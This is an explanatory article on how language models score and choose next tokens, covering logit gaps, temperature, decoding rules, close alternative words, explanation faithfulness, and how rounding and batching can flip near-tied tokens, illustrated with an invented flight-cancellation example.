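# Explaining a language model's word choices through alternatives it scored almost equally

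## How a language model scores and picks its next token

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often together with the space before it, so " delayed" is a single token. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A separate procedure, the decoder, then uses those scores to pick one token and adds it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

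Several tokens often get nearly the same score. The close alternatives at a step are the tokens whose probability is within a stated distance of the chosen token's. They matter for explaining why a model wrote one word and not another because they show what else it could easily have written. They are also easy to misread, because the score alone doesn't show whether an alternative means the same thing as the chosen word or would have led the text to make a different claim.

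### From context to probabilities

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, show how a model scores candidates for its next token, using numbers small enough to check by hand. The context is three tokens that a customer-support system might receive, "refund", "order" and "please". The model's layers condense this context into a list of numbers called a vector. In this toy model the vector has two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, far fewer than in a real model. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, which stays fixed once training ends. To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant specific to that token. The candidate "look up the order" has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and the constant 0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. Three other candidates, "escalate the case", "ask for clarification" and "deny the request",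 score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits at a step need not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. If z(a) is the logit of token a, the probability of a is

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the toy case exp(2.5) is 12.182 and the four exponentials sum to 19.125, which gives the top candidate a probability of 0.637. The others get 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

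Softmax preserves the order of the scores (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, though a tiny one for a word that would be absurd in context.

### The logit gap and temperature

Every logit in the vocabulary enters the sum under the fraction, so a token's probability depends on all of them. Comparing two tokens is simpler. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

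log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(v)).

The same formula for a second token, b, ends in the same sum. Subtract one from the other and the sum drops out:

log p(a) − log p(b) = z(a) − z(b).

This difference is the logit gap, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio p(a)/p(b). *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) uses the cancellation in a proof about training one model on the scores of another, to show that the gap depends directly on only those two logits. If a third token's logit rises, the probabilities of a and b fall by the same factor, so the logit gap doesn't change.

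The identity also lets anyone who knows two tokens' probabilities calculate the gap between their logits without seeing the logits. In the toy example, the gap between the two leading candidates is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15, and ln(0.637/0.202) also comes to 1.15.

Temperature, written T, is a number that divides every logit before softmax, so the gap between two tokens becomes (z(a) − z(b))/T. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and a temperature of 2 halves it. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy model, for example, the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.869 and 0.087 at T = 0.5, a scaled logit gap of 2.30. At T = 2 they have probabilities of 0.453 and 0.255, a gap of 0.57. A positive temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but it does change how close they look, so anyone who quotes a gap should also state the temperature.

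### What the decoder does

The model only produces the scores, and a separate procedure uses them to pick the next token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "decoding" for the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into sequences of text. In practice, most decoding relies on a few simple rules.

Greedy choice always takes the highest-scoring token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, then generates a random number in the interval and takes the token whose segment contains it. Top-k sampling first discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens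 kept varies from step to step. Both methods exclude unlikely tokens, to which softmax still gives small probabilities. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that sampling from the full distribution, including its unrealistic tail, can produce incoherent text.

The split between model and decoder matters for explanation. Hydari and Iqbal consider it imprecise to call language models inherently random. Given the same weights, context and numerical conditions, a model produces the same scores, and the randomness enters when the decoder draws a token. Deployed systems do not always hold the numerical conditions fixed, and rounding can then shift the scores slightly. Software usually treats a temperature of zero as greedy choice, because the scores cannot be divided by zero. Even greedy choice can depend on a rule outside the model,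 since software typically breaks an exact tie by taking the token that comes earlier in the vocabulary list.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes such a pick in a commercial system. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely, and a random number ordinarily decides between them. The watermark replaces the random number generator with a key and the few preceding words, which leaves a pattern that a holder of the key can detect. A complete explanation of why the model chose "grey" may therefore include a key unrelated to the weather. Users also cannot always set the decoder themselves. Requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 model can fail with an error if they specify temperature, top-p or top-k, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

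Anthropic calls the choice between words like "overcast" and "grey" low-stakes because the sentence means much the same with either one. Its examples of high-stakes words are those where one continuation is clearly best, such as the number after "2 + 2 =". These examples leave out cases where two words score almost equally but mean different things.

### A flight to Oslo

Suppose a model is given the text "Fog closed the runway, and the flight to Oslo was" and the decoder, at temperature 1, picks " cancelled". The sentence and its probabilities are invented.

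| Next token | Probability | Logit gap from " cancelled" | Relation to " cancelled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " cancelled" | 0.30 | 0 | the chosen token |
| " delayed" | 0.28 | 0.07 | rival claim |
| " canceled" | 0.24 | 0.22 | rewording |
| " already" | 0.10 | 1.10 | depends on what follows |
| everything else | 0.08 | | |

The gap to " delayed" is ln(0.30/0.28), or 0.07, and the gap to " canceled" is ln(0.30/0.24), or 0.22. " canceled" is the American spelling of the chosen word, so it is a rewording, a close alternative that says the same thing in another form. " delayed" is a rival claim, a close alternative that would make the text say something incompatible. At this step, the rival claim is closer in score to the chosen word than the rewording is, even though the rewording is closer in meaning.

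Adjusting the decoder does not help much. At a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies every gap between scores by ten, " cancelled" has a probability of about 0.62, but " delayed" still has 0.31 and " canceled" has 0.07. Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes " canceled", a harmless spelling variant, but keeps " delayed", which contradicts " cancelled". With plain sampling, changing the random number from 0.29 to 0.31 changes the chosen token from " cancelled" to " delayed".

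The usual measure of how open a choice is is entropy, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, wrote while reasoning about competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that one token had nearly all the probability. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The Oslo step has an entropy of at least 1.49, which would put it in that top fifth, though the comparison is rough because the Oslo sentence is about an airport rather than mathematics.

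Wang and colleagues regard high-entropy tokens as forks where the reasoning can take different directions. In their experiments, lowering the temperature at those tokens alone hurt the model's accuracy more than lowering it at all the others. But the later paper *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example of a high-entropy position that isn't a fork, where "company" and "company's" share the probability. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning, and many were variations in phrasing or calculation. High-entropy tokens may still matter as a group even if most of them affect only the wording, but the spread of scores at a single step isn't enough to tell whether the choice there was substantive.

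### Three questions about one word

The question "Why did the model write that?" combines questions that need different answers. Yin and Neubig (2022) separate them in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, using the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking".

Common methods for explaining why the model predicted "barking" compute an attribution, a score for how much each input token contributed to the output. The token just before the prediction, here "from", usually gets the highest score. This helps explain why the model predicted a verb in "-ing", since that is the form the grammar requires after "from". It doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which fit the grammar equally well.

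One can instead ask why the model predicted "barking" rather than another specific word. The word being explained is the target, and the word it competes with is the foil. Yin and Neubig found that the evidence for "barking" lay in "dog" when the foil was "crying" and in "stop" when the foil was "walking", so the answer depends on the foil even when the prompt and output stay the same. Finally, one can ask how to change the input to make the foil more likely.

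In the Oslo sentence, the words "flight" and "was" explain why " cancelled" appeared at all, but they explain " delayed" equally well. The choice of " cancelled" over " delayed" depends on how the model handled fog and a closed runway, if the input separates the two words to any real extent. The choice of " cancelled" over " canceled" is a matter of spelling, and perhaps "Oslo" made British usage more likely. The outcome might have changed if the prompt had said that the fog merely slowed traffic on the runway or, under sampling, if the random number had been slightly larger.

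### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

The suggestion about "Oslo" sounds reasonable, but so far nothing supports it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's output was correct.

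Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would trust it without good reason. They also argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by learning to trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights, but they would know nothing about how the model reached its answers.

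Close alternatives show how a plausible explanation can mislead. "A closed runway means that nothing takes off, so the flight was cancelled" would satisfy most readers. If the decoder had drawn " delayed" instead, "fog lifts after a few hours, so the flight was delayed" would have satisfied them just as well. Both explanations are about airports and give no information about the model, and they hide the fact that it scored the two words almost equally.

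Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach, since an explanation simplifies what it explains and so must go wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or range of inputs. For an explanation built on close alternatives, finding that out takes several steps:

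1. Collect the tokens that scored almost as high as the chosen one.
2. Rule out near-ties, where the gap is so small that rounding in the hardware could reverse the order.
3. Sort the remaining alternatives into rewordings and rival claims.
4. Swap them into the text and test whether what follows changes.
5. Trace the preference for the target over a foil to the input, and check the result.
6. Find a change to the input, or to the random draw, that would have produced the foil.
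7. Decide whether the alternatives explain the choice or only describe the options.

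## Collecting the alternatives that scored almost as high

The number of alternatives an investigator can see depends on who runs the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who runs such a model can save the logit of every token at every step. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, ran ten small open models over passages from ten books and kept the 2,000 highest logits at each position. Most commercial models run on the provider's computers, and the provider decides which scores to release.

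### What commercial services return

The usual format is the logarithm of each token's probability, or log probability, so the difference between two entries is their logit gap.

OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the settings for log probabilities, temperature and top-p from any request that lets the model reason before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no scores. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, which lifts the restriction. Scores collected that way come from a model answering without reasoning, so they can't explain an answer the same model gave after reasoning. When scores are available, OpenAI returns at most 20 alternatives per token, the number a user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* obtained from the older GPT-4.1 nano.

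Google added log probabilities to its Gemini models in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Developers can request between 1 and 20 top candidates per step (Google, *Content generation parameters*), but Google has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing figures were a bug or a decision (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), a respondent replied that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used those models.

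A list of the 20 highest-scoring tokens is often long enough. At most 20 tokens can each have a probability of 0.05 or more, so the list includes every token at or above that level. With a lower threshold, the list is complete if its last entry falls below the threshold, because no missing token scored higher than that entry. The probabilities of the whole vocabulary sum to one, so subtracting the listed probabilities from one gives the total probability of the missing tokens. Narashiman and colleagues could approximate the missing probabilities by extending the trend of the top 500 scores, but this doesn't identify the tokens they belong to.

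The list of top candidates may also leave out the token the model wrote. Google therefore returns the chosen tokens in a separate list, and an investigator needs both lists.

### Before or after the decoder's adjustments

The same list can mean different things depending on whether the provider recorded it before or after applying temperature and truncation (top-k or top-p). Neither OpenAI's guide nor Google's page on parameters specifies this. Where the interface lets users set the temperature, they can check its effect by sending the same prompt at two temperatures. In the Oslo example, the gap between " cancelled" and " canceled" is 0.22 at temperature 1. If the gap is still 0.22 at temperature 0.5, apart from rounding, the provider recorded the scores before applying temperature. If it roughly doubles to 0.45, the provider recorded them afterwards.

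The sum of the recorded probabilities shows whether they were recorded before or after truncation. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8, for example, keeps " cancelled", " delayed" and " canceled". Their probabilities add up to 0.82 before truncation and to 1 afterwards, because the decoder rescales them to 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. The gaps in log probability between the three are the same either way, which is a good reason to report gaps as well as probabilities.

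An investigator without any scores can request the next word many times and count the results, but this measures small gaps poorly. With 1,000 draws, the difference between the observed shares of " cancelled" and " delayed" has a standard error of about 0.024, larger than the true difference of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 5,800 draws. The counts also include the effects of temperature and truncation. If the model reasons before it answers, each draw may follow different reasoning, so the counts no longer describe a single step.

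### Where to draw the line

Scores don't usually fall into a close group and a distant one. Narashiman and colleagues sorted the logits at each step from highest to lowest and found that they followed a simple curve,

z(r) ≈ μ − α log r,

where z(r) is the logit at rank r, μ is a constant for that step and α is between about 1.4 and 1.7 for trained models. With α = 1.5, the logit falls by 1.04 from first place to second, by 0.14 from tenth to eleventh and by 0.015 from the hundredth to the next. The drops shrink steadily, so there's no obvious place to stop. Sorting random numbers from a bell curve gives a similar shape, so the smoothness is partly a product of sorting. The first few tokens can also depart from a curve fitted to 2,000 ranks, as they do in the Oslo example. But an investigator can't count on a convenient break and has to choose a rule.

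Four rules for choosing the alternatives are common. The first takes a fixed number of the most probable tokens, as in top-k sampling. The second takes the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a given share of the total, as in top-p sampling. The third takes every token above a minimum probability, and the fourth takes every token whose logit is within a set distance of the top token's. The table applies these rules to the Oslo step and to two other invented steps, one where a single token has a probability of 0.99 and one where forty tokens have a probability of 0.02 each. No token in the "everything else" row of the Oslo example has a probability above 0.02.

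| Rule | Oslo step | One token at 0.99 | Forty tokens at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | the four named tokens and four minor ones | the leader and seven tokens with at most 0.01 between them | any eight of the forty |
| Probability of at least 0.03 | " cancelled", " delayed", " canceled", " already" | the leader | none |
| Gap of at most 0.5 from the top | " cancelled", " delayed", " canceled" | the leader | all forty |
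| Half of the total probability | " cancelled", " delayed" | the leader | any 25 of the forty |

The group depends as much on the rule's setting as on the rule. Reducing the maximum gap from 0.5 to 0.1 removes " canceled" from the Oslo group and keeps " delayed". Raising the required share from 0.5 to 0.8 adds " canceled", and raising it to 0.9 also adds " already". Reporting only " cancelled" and " delayed" makes the step look like a choice between two claims, although nearly a quarter of the probability is on " canceled", another spelling of " cancelled".

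The maximum gap seems the best starting point for explaining a choice. A maximum gap of 0.5 keeps every token with at least 61% of the top token's probability, whether the top token's probability is 0.99 or 0.02. An analyst who uses this rule has to state the temperature and whether the gap is measured from the top token or the chosen one. If the decoder had drawn " already", with a probability of 0.10, no other token would be within 0.5 of it, but three tokens would have scored higher. Measuring from the top token would produce a group of three that leaves out " already". In such cases, it is better to report the chosen token's rank and its gap from the top than to present it as one of several close options.

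### A test of two rules on DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares keeping a fixed number of candidate tokens with keeping every token above a minimum probability. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over a series of steps, instead of writing from left to right. Every position therefore has a list of candidates at every step. The researchers had already found that they could restrict the scores passed between steps to the top 8 tokens, or to those with a probability above 0.03, without lowering the model's results on mathematics, science and coding tests.

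They then checked what those tokens were, using 800 user prompts and 48 revision steps. A candidate counted as explained if it matched the token that finally appeared at that position or at one up to ten places away, or if it was similar in meaning to one of those tokens. For the final token at the same position, "similar" meant being among its 50 nearest neighbours in a related model's token vectors. The top 8 contained many tokens that fit none of these categories, especially in the later steps, when the model was often nearly certain of one token and the other seven were little more than noise. With the 0.03 minimum, more than 85% of the candidates fit a category even in the first steps.

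This is good evidence against always taking the top 8, and the reason also applies to ordinary models, since a fixed number includes unlikely tokens even when only one token is likely. It is weaker evidence for 0.03 as a threshold. Many of the explained candidates belonged at a neighbouring position, so they weren't alternatives to the final word. Engels and colleagues also measured probabilities after applying a temperature that fell from 0.8 to 0.4 during the process, which widens the gaps between probabilities in later steps and pushes more of the weaker tokens below 0.03.

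### Close alternatives and acceptable words

A writer might also have used a token further down the ranking. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written text and checked whether each rule for selecting tokens would have kept the writer's token. Keeping the top 10 tokens left out 18.8% of the writers' choices. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 kept 86 tokens on average and left out 8.8%, while a minimum probability of 0.0009 kept an average of only 44 and left out 6.7%. Garcés Arias and colleagues attribute the advantage of a minimum probability to steps with many plausible words, where it keeps more tokens.

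Those thresholds let in far too many tokens for collecting close alternatives, since a token with a probability of 0.0009 is not close to one with 0.30. But the results limit what we can infer from a token's absence. If " grounded" is missing from the Oslo group, the model gave it a low score, but a person could still have written it.

### Words split over several tokens

Models score tokens rather than words, so a single word choice may involve several steps. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) give an example in which GPT-2 continues "In the kingdom of the blind, the" with "one-eyed", which it writes as " one", "-" and "eyed". The candidates at the first step include " one", which could also begin "one man" or "one who sees". Vieira and colleagues also warn that results can depend on whether the prompt ends with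 a space. The token " delayed" includes its own space, so after a prompt that ends in "was " the model would have to continue with a different token.

Splitting words into tokens can change a gap even when the probabilities of the whole words stay the same. Suppose another model gives the same probabilities to the words in the Oslo example but has no single token for " cancelled" or " canceled". It writes both as " cancel" followed by "led" or "ed". At the first step, " cancel" has a probability of 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54 and " delayed" has 0.28. The gap is now 0.66 instead of 0.07, so " delayed" is no longer a close alternative under a maximum gap of 0.5.

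We can fix this by extending each candidate until the word is complete and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. After " cancel", the model gives "led" 0.556 and "ed" 0.444, so " cancelled" gets 0.54 × 0.556 = 0.30 and " canceled" gets 0.54 × 0.444 = 0.24, as before. A word is complete only when the next token starts a new word or is punctuation, so the calculation for a short word such as " delay" must include the probability that it ends there.

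The same word can also appear more than once in the list. Suppose " delay" has a probability of 0.02 and "ed" follows it half the time. This produces the same text as " delayed", so its probability of 0.01 is added to that word's total, which becomes 0.29. If " Cancelled" has a probability of 0.01, an analyst can also add it to " cancelled" for a total of 0.31, but only by judging that capitals don't matter here. Both totals add probabilities because adding logits would give a meaningless number.

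These calculations should use probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds of choosing one of the two spellings over " delayed" would be 1.9 to 1 in the model with whole-word tokens. In the model that starts with " cancel", they would be 3.7 to 1, because the lower temperature favours that shared token before the two spellings separate.

Extending a candidate requires running the model again with that candidate added to the text. This is simple with open weights, but some commercial interfaces don't let users supply the start of an answer. Vieira and colleagues offer a more general method, which converts token scores into probabilities for strings of characters. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fast approximation of this method processed 46 characters per second with very little error.

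### How tuning changes the list

Most people use models that developers have tuned to follow instructions after initial training on text. Part of that tuning often rewards outputs that people or automatic graders prefer. In a common version, the ideal tuned model would multiply each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is a constant that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. A small difference in reward can then make a close alternative much less likely than the top choice. If answers with " cancelled" receive a reward 0.1 higher than the same answers with " canceled", and β is 0.1, the gap between the spellings' natural-log probabilities grows from 0.22 to 1.22. The American spelling falls from 80% of the British spelling's probability to about 30%.

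Over many steps, this kind of training tends to concentrate probability on fewer outputs, so a tuned model will often have fewer close alternatives than its base model. Training can also create new close alternatives. If answers with " canceled" earned 0.02 more instead, the gap would shrink to 0.02. The base model's list is therefore a poor substitute for the tuned model's, even when only the base model's weights are public. The smooth curve that Narashiman and colleagues found also comes only from models without such tuning, and tuned models may not follow it.

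## What decides between two tokens that are nearly tied

In the Oslo example, " cancelled" scored 0.07 above " delayed". When the gap is that small, something unrelated to the prompt's content can decide between the two words. If the decoder samples, the choice comes down to a random draw, and if it always takes the highest-scoring token, the way the hardware rounds its sums can determine which word scores higher.

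### The random draw

At temperature 1, a gap of 0.07 gives " cancelled" about 52% of the draws that produce one of the two words, which is close to a coin toss. The lower-scoring token still gets 27% of such draws when the gap is 1 and 5% when it is 3, so there is no natural cutoff above which chance stops mattering.

Software computes its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so someone who saved the seed and the scores can replay the draw. The seed alone isn't always enough, because, as *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out, a different order of computation can change both the sequence of random numbers and the scores.

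### How rounding swaps two tokens

Computers store most numbers in rounded form. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. FP16, also 16-bit, keeps 11, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24. In all three formats, the storable values are further apart for larger numbers. BF16 values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) notes that they are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, where many logits fall.

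Because the hardware rounds as it adds, the order of the additions affects the result. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up from 1 to the next value BF16 can represent, 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1.

Every logit depends on many long sums of this kind. A graphics processor (GPU) may split a long sum into parts, add up each part and combine the results. How it splits the sum can depend on the size of the calculation. Providers usually process several users' requests together as a batch, so the number of requests in the batch can change the order of additions for each request.

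Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) instead attributes it to changes in batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the service. For a given batch size the order is normally fixed, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times produces exactly the same result each time. Later tests support this explanation. When Khan and Kumar R reran 60 prompts without changing anything, all 60 texts came out the same, but running prompts in batches of four changed 69% of the texts.

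The type and number of GPUs and the numeric format can also affect which token is chosen. So can speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them in a single pass. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, van den Bosch (2026) measured how often speculative decoding changes the output.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state exactly when small shifts in the logits change the order. If token a leads token b, and rounding shifts their logits by Δz(a) and Δz(b), then b overtakes a when

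Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b).

A shift that moves both logits equally doesn't change which token scores higher. In the Oslo example, a fall of 0.04 for " cancelled" and a rise of 0.04 for " delayed" would be enough to change it. In TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, Du and colleagues found about as much accumulated error in texts that stayed the same as in texts that diverged. The two groups differed in the gap between the top two tokens.

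Yuan and colleagues show such a swap in BF16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between their log-probabilities shrank from 0.125 to almost zero.

After a swap, the model scores every later token in a different context, so the texts can diverge further. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy choice and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

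Unlike that first swap, some swaps change whether the answer is correct. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and FP16. It solved 27 in one format and 28 in the other, but it solved 19 of the problems in only one format.

### Rounding also affects sampling

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models in BF16 on four types of GPU, 50 times per setting, and compared probabilities only for tokens that followed identical text. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from softmax, because a small shift in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. A logit shift of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025 and one of 0.99 by only 0.001.

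The three leading tokens in the Oslo example are in the sensitive range. If rounding lowers " cancelled" from 0.30 to 0.29, a random number of 0.295 produces " delayed" instead. Saved probabilities can therefore be misleading even when the chosen word hasn't changed. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) reports an extreme case in models that sort texts into categories. Changing only the shape of the batch shifted as much as 56.7 percentage points of probability between categories in BF16, but changed no predicted category in FP32.

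### How often the text changes

The table shows the share of greedy outputs that changed in four studies. MATH500 and GSM8K are sets of math problems, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Study | Model and task | What varied | Precision | Outputs that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | GPU type, number of GPUs, batch size | BF16 | over 90% |
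| Yuan and colleagues | the same | the same | FP32 | 2.2% |
| Khan and Kumar R | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K and ARC | batch of four instead of one | BF16 | 69% |
| Du and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B, GSM8K | number format | BF16 against FP16 | 59% |
| van den Bosch | Mistral-7B, general, medical and legal text | speculative decoding | FP16 | 6% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because longer texts have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues allowed the DeepSeek model up to 32,768 tokens, while van den Bosch's texts had 100. Rates per token are much lower. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models in BF16, counting only steps before the texts had diverged. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 was 0.48%. If that rate were constant, half of all texts would have diverged after about 145 tokens.

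### How common near-ties are

Van den Bosch found 47 distinct points where speculative decoding led to a different token. At those points, the median gap between the top two tokens was 0, an exact tie in FP16, and the largest was 0.023. Across all 30,000 positions, the median gap was 3.0, and only 1.1% of positions had a gap of 0.023 or less.

BF16 stores numbers more coarsely, so near-ties are more common. In Khan and Kumar R's tests, 1.5% of positions were exact ties and 8.1% had a gap of 0.25 or less. Nearly all of the 296 first divergences were in that 8.1%, and none had a gap above 0.375. A 500-token answer would have five or six near-ties at van den Bosch's rate and about 40 at the BF16 rate. *FACT* (2026), a study of speculative decoding, found a similar pattern. In BF16, 128 of 12,800 positions disagreed, about 92% of them at exact ties, while all 52,224 positions agreed in FP32.

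Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first when conditions such as batch size change, but it usually doesn't. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared batches of 1 and 32 on Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16. Of 32,640 steps, 1,405 had a gap below 0.05, and 62 of those changed their top token. None of the steps with larger gaps did.

### Measuring the noise

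Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also describe how to measure the effect of batching on the gap. With one more step, their method becomes a test of whether a choice has a winner to explain:

1. Run a set of texts through the model one at a time and save the logits of the leading tokens at each step.
2. Run them again in exactly the same way. Any difference means that something besides the batch is varying.
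3. Run the same texts in batches and save the logits of the same tokens. Keep the preceding text identical, so that only the calculation differs.
4. Calculate how much the gap between the top two tokens changed at each step. The noise level is the size of change that 99.9% of steps don't exceed.
5. Treat a gap below the noise level as having no winner to explain.

The second step is only a control. An identical rerun normally repeats the same rounding errors, so getting the same word twice doesn't show whether different errors would change it. The third step needs several batch sizes and text lengths because some combinations happen to hide the noise. With texts of 384 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half of the gaps and a batch of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect.

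Measuring the noise is safer than borrowing a figure, because studies disagree about how batch size affects it. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect for batch sizes between 2 and 64. But a noise level measured on one set of prompts can work for other prompts on the same setup. Khan and Kumar R set a limit of 0.375 using 42 prompts and tested it on 138 new ones. The noise exceeded the limit at only 0.6% of positions, and the limit caught all 309 token changes.

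Users of a commercial service can't control the batch. If the service returns scores, they can send the same request at different times and record how much the gap varies. This probably underestimates the noise, because they can't know whether the batch size changed.

### The Oslo gap at two noise levels

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured noise levels of 0.375 in BF16 and 0.047 in FP16 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Suppose the model in the Oslo example has the same noise levels and uses greedy decoding.

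In BF16, the gap of 0.07 is far below the noise, and the gap of 0.22 between " cancelled" and " canceled" is below it too. Rounding could have put any of the three words first, so their order isn't meaningful. A BF16 system might not even record a gap of 0.07, because it can only store gaps between logits of 16 to 32 as multiples of 0.125. If it recorded a gap of 0, the software's tie-breaking rule would determine the choice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating the final layer in FP32, which measures the gap more finely but doesn't remove errors from earlier layers. When Du and colleagues recalculated the final layer in FP32 wherever TinyLlama's top two tokens were almost tied, only 63% of GSM8K texts matched between formats, up from 41%.

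In FP16, a gap of 0.07 is above the noise level, so " cancelled" would normally win and it makes sense to look for a reason. But the largest FP16 shifts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw were 0.086 on one GPU and 0.133 on another, and either could reverse that gap. A 2026 attribution study used a much stricter minimum gap of 1.

The BF16 verdict stands even though " cancelled" might lead by 0.07 every time if the whole model ran in FP32. That lead would be a real property of the model's weights and worth reporting, but it can't fully explain why a BF16 system wrote " cancelled", because it wasn't enough to guarantee the word in BF16. If the decoder samples, greater precision hardly helps, because even with a stable gap of 0.07, " delayed" would be chosen in 48% of the draws that pick one of the two.

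### The winner and the finalists

Even if nothing in the prompt explains why " cancelled" beat " delayed", there may be a good explanation of why both scored so high. The token " already" trails " cancelled" by 1.10, almost three times the BF16 noise level. Every token outside the four named ones has a probability of at most 0.02 and trails by at least 2.7. Rounding is very unlikely to close gaps this large. Sampling picks a word at random, but according to the probabilities the model computes. Fog, the closed runway and the grammar of the sentence may help explain why most of the probability went to three words about disrupted flights.

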